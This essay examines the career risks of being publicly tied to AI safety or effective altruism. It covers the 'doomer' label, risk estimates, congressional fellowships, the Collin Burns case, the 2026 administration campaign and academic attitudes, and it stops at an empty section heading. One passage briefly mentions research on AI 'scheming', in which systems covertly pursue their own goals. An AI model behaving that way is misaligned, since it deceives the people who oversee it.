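# "Doomer" stigma: the career risks of visible ties to AI safety

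## What the "doomer" label means and how a tie becomes visible

"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative label for someone who thinks advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who want to work on that danger often hear that they can lose a job, a meeting or the respect of colleagues if they are publicly linked to "AI doom" or to the effective altruism movement, which was an early funder of the work. This warning predates the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in September 2026, but the campaign has made it easier to believe. It is hard to establish whether the warning is right, partly because the label is so loose and employers seldom explain a rejection.

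An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them, and much of it is unrelated to extinction. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It grew through universities, philanthropy and online communities in the 2010s, when its causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). AI safety later became a major focus, especially for the movement's "longtermists", who give high priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe.

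A visible tie is any link to AI safety or EA that an employer, colleague or journalist can find, such as a past job, a grant, a signature or a forum post. Such a tie may show that a movement has influenced someone or that they take part in it (affiliation) without showing that they describe themselves as a member (identity).

A person's beliefs, the label others apply, the employer on their CV and their source of funding may not match. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. But he rejects the "doomer" label: "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said in an interview that Lichtenberg (2025) covered in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep EA ties, yet Amodei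 has not identified as an effective altruist, as Scribner notes. An Anthropic engineer with no opinion about extinction still has the company's name on her CV.

### One word for several views

Merriam-Webster's general definition of *doomer* is an extreme pessimist, often one who believes that efforts to solve the problem are futile. That describes almost nobody in AI safety, since people who thought the work futile would be unlikely to apply for it. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes this fatalism, which is uncommon in relation to AI, from two views that do attract the label. The first, held by many AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI companies, is that extinction is plausible enough to justify real sacrifices to prevent it. The second is that extinction is very likely but still worth fighting. Its best-known holders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the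 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research organisation in Berkeley.

Insiders express the difference with p(doom), a guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. AISafety.info also presents a scale by Rob Bensinger that replaces the single label with four. The table applies his scale to some published estimates.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Bensinger's term |
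|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer and sceptic | below 0.01% | p(doom) | risk fractionalist (under 2%) |
| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | about 3% | AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | AGI-wary (2–20%) |
| AI researchers, 2023 median | 5% | extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | AGI-wary |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | p(doom) | AGI-wary |
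| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | AGI-wary to AGI-alarmed (20–80%) |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom) | AGI-grim (over 80%) |

The LeCun and Metaculus figures come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and the last three from Scribner. The researchers' median comes from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses as a benchmark. The 1,321 respondents to that question gave a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median, so a minority must have given very high numbers. None of these figures is a measurement, and Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess".

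In its broad sense, the belief is common. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports this finding from a September poll. The same month, CBS News covered the worry nationally in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and leading AI pioneers backed a similar warning by the Anthropic researcher Paul Christiano (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

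Experts also don't divide neatly into doomers and everyone else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. The survey also found two clusters of opinion, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent, so the label has some basis, but many experts fall somewhere in between.

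People called "doomers" object to the word for several reasons. Amodei says it misstates his aims, because he wants the benefits of AI and considers himself more bullish than most about its progress. Yet he also called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense", which suggests that even people who resent the label want to distinguish themselves from those who are more worried. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Garrison Lovely's December 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, reports that many people given the label prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety. In the same article, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to the common caricature that the case for concern depends on dangerous AI arriving very soon. AISafety.info adds that the word mixes up how likely someone thinks extinction is with what they want governments to do about it.

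Another worry is that the label harms debate, because a "doomer" who lowers her risk estimate from 30% to 5% on new evidence looks like a deserter. Field counts the term among the signs that the debate has turned tribal. Some people who use it plainly mean it as an insult. Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen called AI safety critics "a cult". Others use it because it is short and no substitute has caught on. Lovely, who writes about the people it describes with some sympathy, put it in a headline.

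### How effective altruism got attached, and what damaged its name

The association between EA and AI safety has a factual basis. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety work, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic drew early staff and money from EA circles. EA also spread through the universities and online communities where many young researchers first encountered the arguments about AI risk. An outsider who keeps seeing the same funders and acquaintances will reasonably suspect a common cause, but having a grant or a friend in the movement does not mean that someone shares its philosophy.

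The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had publicly promoted EA and his foundation had given to its projects, so the scandal became associated with the movement. The damage was clearest among EA community members. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 summary of several surveys, their satisfaction fell by half a point to a point on a ten-point scale, and over 30% reported a substantial loss of trust in EA's leaders or public figures. Most people outside the movement had not noticed. Of 233 students who had encountered EA, 13 mentioned FTX or its founder.

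Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies attitudes to effective altruism (EA) and its causes, surveyed about 5,600 US adults in early 2025 and estimated that only 1% to 2% really knew what EA was. Of those, 65% to 70% viewed it favourably and 20% to 28% unfavourably. Under the stricter test of awareness, people who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. This is consistent with the FTX scandal having done lasting damage to EA's reputation, but people who follow financial scandals may also differ from others in other ways that affect their ratings.

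National averages are nearly irrelevant to careers, because the people who hire for AI laboratories and congressional offices probably know far more about EA than the average adult. One reader of the 2023 summary asked whether anyone planned to survey machine-learning researchers and the Bay Area technology scene, guessing that opinion there was much worse. The person who replied knew of no such plans. The summary mentions claims that policy workers were "unusually spooked" by FTX but has no data on them.

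In November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned several days later. Rethink Priorities refers to OpenAI board members "reportedly motivated by EA principles", and critics treated the firing as proof that EA's adherents would wreck a company for their beliefs, though the board's public complaint was about Altman's candour. The surveys in the 2023 summary predate the firing, and the 2025 survey tested for an effect from FTX but not from OpenAI, so any judgment of how much the firing harmed EA's reputation among employers rests on impressions.

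### From a tie to a cost

A tie to AI safety can harm a person's career only if someone who controls something the person wants finds the tie, infers a belief or loyalty from it, and acts on that inference.

A tie may never form if a person declines a grant or doesn't sign a statement. But many ties form without anyone deciding to create them, as when a student goes to a few reading groups or a researcher's employer accepts money from a new donor. Someone who wanted to avoid every such tie would have to stay out of much of the field.

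Some ties are easy to find because they are public by design. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, and its website lists names and job titles. Other ties surface because someone goes looking. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes long threads on Twitter "exposing" former employees and public figures who warn about AI. Obscurity protects most people. A recruiter with several hundred applications will not read a candidate's old forum comments, though a journalist or a political vetter might.

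People who notice a tie to AI safety can misinterpret it. The critics Johnston describes assume that if a funder paid for the work, its warning must be part of a bought campaign. A signature on *Pacing the Frontier* might likewise look like hostility to the industry, even though OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it. Some managers won't draw such conclusions. A manager who has never heard of EA will read nothing into an EA fellowship, and one who knows the field well enough will understand that taking a grant doesn't mean sharing the funder's beliefs.

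The reader must then have some power over the person. An anonymous account can't deny anyone a job, although it can alert someone who can. Andreessen's opinion matters more because his firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies. The White House's opinion matters to anyone who hopes to work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body that began as the AI Safety Institute. A candidate who can turn to other employers and funders is less exposed to any one of them.

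A hostile reader with power over a candidate's career may still do nothing, perhaps because her skills are scarce, a trusted colleague vouches for her, or the employer fears the publicity. Readers who do act often do something small, such as not inviting her to an event or ranking her CV lower. Some employers, especially AI safety organisations, count the same tie in a candidate's favour.

The size of the risk is easy to misjudge, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an employer finds a given tie one time in four, reads it as a disqualifying loyalty one time in four, and acts on that reading half the time. The tie then counts against the candidate in 1 application out of 32, or about 3%. Over thirty independent applications, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (31/32)^30, or about 61%. Under these assumptions, most people with the tie could truthfully say that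 it had hurt them, even though the risk in any single application was small.

### Evidence, and the experiment nobody seems to have run

A documented removal from a job, with a stated reason, is the best evidence about a single case because the job, the date and the decision-maker are known. The stated reason may still be a pretext. Cases that reach the press also involve prominent people and public fights, so they are weak evidence of an unknown graduate's risk.

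Anonymous testimony can reveal less public events, such as a remark in a hiring meeting. But outsiders can rarely check it, and people with a grievance have more reason to come forward than people to whom nothing happened.

Attitude surveys cover more people, but they measure opinions rather than hiring decisions, and a manager who dislikes EA may hire its members anyway. The results also depend on who answers. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. If people who find the subject ridiculous were less likely to reply, the results understate the stigma.

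People's own fears are the weakest evidence of the risk, but they still matter because they change what people disclose and where they apply. A contributor to the 2023 summary of FTX surveys guessed that EAs in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's dramas.

Counting cases does not solve these problems. Rejected applicants rarely learn why, and any reason they are given may be a polite substitute. The count would also miss people who successfully hid a tie and people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Comparing hiring rates would mislead too, because people with ties differ from people without them in other ways. The safety researchers in Field's sample, for example, were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than the other experts. If such a group lost out on engineering jobs, the cause might be the label or weaker engineering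 skills.

An audit study would show whether employers react to the subject of AI safety, the funder or the effective altruism (EA) movement. Researchers would send employers fictitious CVs that match in education, experience and skill, assign the tie at random, and compare how many candidates get a call back. Economists have long used this design to measure racial discrimination in hiring. One version of the CV could list a research fellowship in "machine-learning reliability" and another the same fellowship in "AI safety". A third could add a grant from Coefficient Giving, and a fourth a role in a university EA group. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

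Part of the explanation may be the number of applications needed. If 10% of the neutral CVs got a call back, detecting a fall to 8% at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 3,200 applications for each version. Detecting a fall to 5% would take about 430. Large technology employers advertise enough jobs to make that conceivable, but AI policy offices in Washington do not, and someone in such a small field would soon notice that nobody had met the invented fellow. The method also covers only the first screening, whereas senior posts tend to be filled through personal networks, where a tie is most likely to be known already.

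## Lost posts and lost access in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI. Lazzaro (2023) reported in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Schumer's three lieutenants on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for AI licensing, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees involved in AI rules.

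### Who pays the fellow

Much of the attention fell on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that gives people with technical backgrounds about ten weeks of part-time training, then funds them for a year or two in a government office or think tank. Most of its fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and given almost $3 million for its first class. The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits cover such salaries.

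It can still be a conflict of interest. An ordinary Senate aide is paid by the Senate and answers to a senator, whom voters can remove. A Horizon fellow is paid by a non-profit whose first money came from a foundation that has firm views on AI policy and is not accountable to voters. The foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The fellow may then help write rules for Anthropic and its competitors. This matters even if nobody gives her instructions, because the funder has already decided that the office will get an AI specialist when the office might have preferred someone on housing, and some of the fellow's obvious next jobs are at organisations with the same funder.

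Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the programme independently and that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". He said Horizon takes no policy positions and turns away donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Each fellow and her host office decide what she works on. On the funder's side, Moskovitz made a real concession, but only in 2025, two years after the Politico story. He moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

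Horizon's reply deals well with the charge that donors dictate to fellows. It is less convincing on selection, because a fundraising rule won't screen out a donor who expects that more AI specialists in government will bring more attention to AI risk. But the host chooses the fellow and can ignore her advice, and an office with no technical staff may have to rely on lobbyists. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

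The dispute is about funding, which matters to someone weighing a career because a fellow who rejects the extinction argument is as exposed as one who worries about it. The exposure did not obviously end the fellows' careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation and therefore sympathetic, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which is much more critical, agrees that many fellows get full-time offers and treats this as part of the problem. Neither source covers people whom no office would take.

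### From the funder to named people

The dispute reached the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in December 2023. NIST was setting up the AI Safety Institute and planned to fund AI research at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank with a long history in defence research. Leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to complain that it had not made public how it would award the money. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, has longstanding EA ties, and VentureBeat reported that he also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, until the end of that year. These ties gave people a reason to examine the grant, but a grant without a visible competition would be open to criticism whoever received it, so the letter is only weak evidence of a penalty for EA ties.

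VentureBeat also asked people in and around Washington what they thought of effective altruism (EA), and their answers bear more directly on whether colleagues respect people in the movement. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND itself, said neither EA nor its pro-acceleration rival was "particularly helpful". Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, was irritated by the idea that officials had needed "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" to alert them to AI's risks. An anonymous biosecurity researcher had told Politico that EA-linked funding amounted to "an epic infiltration". Yet an AI specialist at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, knew of EA mainly as something to do with ethical AI. Several people who did know the movement seemed more interested in coexisting with it than in attacking it on the record.

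By November 2025 the reporting had moved on to what individual fellows did. The Washington Examiner went through profiles that Horizon had published and found two that mentioned work on export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists favour these controls, though the Examiner acknowledged that national security hawks also want them for their own reasons. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow while his office and Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters about the chipmaker Nvidia. Banks later introduced a bill to give American customers priority for top chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill, and the article offers no evidence of this. Horizon replied that it does not screen applicants for ideology, and a person close to the institute said some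 fellows were sceptical of effective altruism.

The Examiner's April 2026 article named officials, including Matheny and Benjamin Buchanan. Matheny held senior posts in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022, and he used the personnel act to bring in Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan then helped design the chip controls, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

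Any link between donors and policy is indirect, and the Washington Examiner's own documents show a weakness in it. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers were funding his White House work. The Washington Examiner also concedes that donors often back people who already agree with them. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Senator Ted Cruz had made the general charge in 2024, arguing in letters to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their funders.

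Criticism of the network has nearly reversed since 2023, when critics in Politico's reporting feared it would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies immediately. By 2026, the administration's side was complaining that the network wanted rules so tough that they would hold America back against China. A former fellow can't escape both accusations by changing her policy views, and the grant stays on her CV whatever those views are.

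### Collin Burns and the Anthropic feud

The best-documented case of a lost post is that of Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI in April 2026, but he lost the position within days.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published the department's version on 23 April. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) says Burns was still in onboarding when Commerce instead selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post reported that the administration had pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason and says he served four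 days.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone four days into a job may well still be onboarding. Commerce gave a reason for liking Fall, his scientific leadership, but none for changing its mind about Burns, and "a different direction" is the sort of phrase employers use when they would rather not give one. They do differ on whether Burns ever really held the post. Straight Arrow News calls him CAISI's previous director, while Mitchell describes a man on his way in. (Her article originally stated that he would leave CAISI, and a correction withdrew that.)

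The Post's explanation is probably right, or at least the best available. But Commerce surely knew where Burns had worked when it picked him. If he lost the position because of his Anthropic tie, most likely someone with more power noticed it late and objected.

Friction between Anthropic and the Trump administration began in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), when the company was annoying Trump's allies in the technology industry by presenting itself as more safety-conscious than its competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance for the Pentagon, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared it a supply-chain risk to national security. AEI, a conservative think tank, found the Pentagon's underlying concerns legitimate but its procedure seriously flawed. Under its own memo, the department had 180 days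 to renegotiate its AI contracts, but it designated Anthropic a risk after 53 days.

Two months later, Commerce was proposing to put a recent Anthropic employee in charge of the federal body that tests Anthropic's models. Even a friendly administration might have hesitated, because people shouldn't evaluate their last employer. Commerce did not give this reason, though it easily could have.

The evidence suggests that Burns lost the post mainly because of his tie to Anthropic, rather than his beliefs or any link to effective altruism (EA). Neither Mitchell nor Straight Arrow News mentions his views on extinction or any link to EA, but both mention Anthropic. If his beliefs had been the obstacle, Commerce would have had little reason to choose an AI safety researcher at all. The same applies to EA, if he had any visible tie to it. An Anthropic engineer with no interest in AI risk might have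 met the same objection, whereas a safety researcher from Google might not have.

The employer and the belief are not cleanly separate explanations, though, because Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon over safeguards that follow from its ideas about AI risk. When the government imposed export controls in June that led Anthropic to take its newest models offline, a source familiar with the administration's thinking blamed the company for failing to "appreciate the ideological differences", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The same source also complained of bad communication, and the White House cited access to a model by a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. An official who distrusts Anthropic for all of these reasons need not work out which of them applies to a former employee. The distrust had limits. Mitchell notes a report that the National Security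 Agency was using Anthropic's powerful Mythos Preview model in the month Burns lost the job.

Commerce confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July, three months after his appointment (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and Straight Arrow News counted him as the third CAISI chief to leave in about a year. His departure left the agency without a permanent head (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). It still had none in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Nobody has attributed Fall's exit to EA or Anthropic. Short tenures at CAISI therefore prove little by themselves, and the case that stigma played a part in Burns's removal rests almost entirely on the reason reporters obtained for it.

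### The September 2026 campaign

In September 2026, after several AI company chiefs and other prominent figures called for slower development, the administration attacked effective altruism (EA) by name. Until then, officials had mostly criticised a company, while reporters had mostly written about funding. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, put EA-linked organisations in what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. Scribner collected these remarks within a day or two. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026)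 had described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The Pentagon's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism," matters more for careers than its tone suggests, because it presents the movement as a rival loyalty. A fellow facing the 2023 complaint had a good answer, that her funder did not control her, but a person can't rebut a charge of divided loyalty by pointing to a donor policy. Michael's remark also conflated EA and AI safety, so a researcher with no ties to the movement could fall under the same suspicion. These speakers have more power than a newspaper. Michael is a senior official in a department that hires for and funds much technical work, and a president can turn down a political appointee without giving a reason. Sacks has influence but, as an outside adviser, no posts of his own to fill.

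As of early December 2026, no public report appears to name anyone whom the government has rejected for a job, removed or investigated over a tie to EA or AI safety since the campaign began. Burns lost his post five months before the campaign started.

This absence is some evidence against a purge of serving staff, which would probably leak, since the news about Burns came out within days. It is much weaker evidence against quiet refusals, which leave no vacancy for a reporter to ask about. Twelve weeks is also a short time in federal hiring.

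### People who kept their posts

Paul Christiano is the strongest counterexample. He developed the technique of training AI on human feedback while at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, and is one of the people most visibly tied to concern about AI catastrophe. In early 2024, when word spread that he would join the AI Safety Institute, NIST staff threatened to resign over his association with EA, according to at least two anonymous sources who spoke to VentureBeat. He got the job anyway, and NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named him head of AI safety.

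More surprisingly, Christiano stayed on after Trump took office and the institute became CAISI. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, the foundation's announcement credited him with government experience "spanning two administrations". He has probably left CAISI by now, though the sources differ. The announcement described his role there in the present tense, but Axios wrote in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he "served as" a senior technical adviser. In November, Patel (2026) introduced him in *Paul Christiano* as head of the Alignment Research Center and listed the government job among his previous ones. None of these sources suggests that anyone forced him out.

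Christiano's survival in government shows that neither belief nor a reputation for EA automatically barred someone from federal work under Trump, at least before September. A newcomer might not get the same treatment, because Christiano was already inside when the administration changed, had skills that few people in government could match, and was advising an agency that Burns would have led. He was also less outspoken for much of that time than he has since become. He wrote only in September, on joining OpenAI's board, that he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

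Congress looks more hospitable than the executive branch. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republican offices and six with Democratic ones by November 2025. The conservative Heritage Foundation had taken Horizon fellows too. Two years earlier, Politico had reported who funded the fellows, so a Republican office that wanted to avoid EA money could have turned them down. However, these placements predate the September campaign, and an office that has since stopped taking fellows would probably not announce it.

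Public concern about AI gives legislators some political protection when they take up the subject. In a Politico poll that September, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That concern doesn't protect an aide if the objection is to a grant from Coefficient Giving or two years at Anthropic, and those are the ties Washington's investigators have looked for.

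## Standing among machine-learning researchers, AI companies and other employers

Machine-learning researchers had doubts about AI safety long before politicians took an interest in it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act according to human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared this distrust to the suspicion people have of someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Both accounts appear in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from around the end of 2025. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety, but this is less of a concern because the article is critical of the field.

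Part of the stigma came from the origins of the ideas. Modern alignment research grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, and many prominent researchers credit these, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. A professor who first heard of the subject from a keen student who had read these works might well have been reminded of religion. Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley worked on the subject from more conventional academic positions, but only a handful of other established academics did the same.

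### The belief and the papers

A hiring committee might turn down an alignment researcher because she thinks AI could kill everyone, or because it thinks her papers are weak. She probably couldn't tell which from the rejection letter. Critics of the field can find plenty to complain about in its papers.

Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, an online forum popular among people interested in AI risk, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Working in alignment is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, because authors must also win the trust of existing members. In 2023 Krueger reported that researchers outside universities told him they avoided the usual conferences because they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were busy. These reasons would not impress a hiring committee. Krueger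 also warned that some of the claims on LessWrong lead established academics to conclude that its users are ignorant and very sure of themselves.

Skipping peer review is not unusual. Machine-learning researchers of every kind post papers online before review, and Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already. But safety preprints have different readers from mainstream ones, which reach specialists who will recognise an old method under a new name. Researchers in natural-language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, keep "rediscovering" existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues.

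Another complaint is about money. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and a small group of like-minded donors pays for much of the training. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what they saw. The researchers making this comparison take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

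A candidate can respond to criticism of her work by submitting to a conference, citing the older literature and finding a co-author from outside AI safety circles. None of that will help with someone who finds the belief itself cultish. But the two problems make each other worse. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so organisations turned to donors who worried about AI, most of whom had ties to EA. The narrow funding that academics now distrust is partly a result of the establishment's earlier lack of interest.

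Attitudes have since softened. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, with no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. This is good evidence that the stigma has not scared students away, but weaker evidence about the professors who might later hire them, especially as EA-aligned donors help to fund MATS. Still, departments respond to incentives, which Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe used to explain the pull of mechanistic interpretability in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

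### What researchers believe, and what they think their colleagues believe

More than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Two years earlier, a University College London survey had found opinion more divided, with four in ten respondents opposed to developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). The questions differed, so these figures don't establish a trend. Researchers might also want to slow down because of jobs or cybersecurity, without expecting AI to cause human extinction. But a researcher who tells colleagues that AI is moving too fast is now expressing a common view.

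The researchers' 5% median for extinction comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions gathered in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents got slightly different versions of the extinction question, such as one limited to the next hundred years, and the medians were 5% or 10%. When the results were first released, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

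AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives fairly strong evidence that the results don't just reflect worried people being keener to reply. The team wrote to about 20,000 authors, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", paid people to take part and heard back from 15%. The stronger evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, since that group is unlikely to include many activists.

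The survey's wording is more open to criticism than its sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to how the questions were framed, and a better sample wouldn't answer that objection. AI Impacts varies the wording to see whether the answers change, but every version still introduces the idea of extinction to people who may never have considered it.

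In summer 2024, according to their first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL researchers asked an open question that did not mention extinction: "What worries you most about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% concerned existential risk and another 4.0% the alignment and control of AI. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. Karanam, who hand-coded most of these answers, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most researchers are not preoccupied with the apocalypse. That is fair, but a person can take a danger seriously without putting it first. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might well name misinformation, which is already here, as her main worry. The UCL sample also has problems, including a response rate that AI Impacts, admittedly a rival, puts at 4%.

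The tone of the UCL material is as useful as the percentages for judging how colleagues will react. Hype was the main worry in about 5% of answers, a larger share than existential risk. One respondent, who was troubled by armies and "profit-hungry corporations", added that rogue superintelligence was not the concern. O'Donovan (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, recommends work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". People who think hype is the real problem are probably the most likely to mark down an applicant who talks about extinction.

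The AI Impacts survey's median estimate for the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, yet for much of that time academics regarded alignment as fringe, and people often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried. Part of the explanation must be that writing "5%" on a form has no consequences for the respondent, and a professor can do so and still think alignment research is a waste of time. But many researchers may also have misjudged one another's views.

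A 2022 survey of natural-language-processing researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues shows how to test for this. They asked respondents for their views on disputed questions in the field, then asked them to guess how many colleagues agreed with each position. Comparing the guesses with the real answers shows where researchers misjudge their colleagues' views. Respondents were far off on some questions, greatly overestimating, for example, how many colleagues believed that ever-larger models would solve the field's important problems.

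Suppose most researchers thought AI risk was a reasonable worry but wrongly believed that most of their colleagues found it ridiculous. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. A student would then hide her interest from a supervisor who shares it, and the supervisor would take her silence as further proof that nobody cares. A few loud sceptics could keep the stigma going, because everyone else would mistake them for the majority. Publishing the real numbers might be enough to weaken it. But if researchers' guesses about their colleagues turned out to be accurate, the student would be right to be careful.

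Even accurate guesses about employers' beliefs would not predict whom they hire. A professor who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% may reject an alignment researcher for sloppy experiments, and one who puts it at zero may hire her because she brings a grant.

### AI companies

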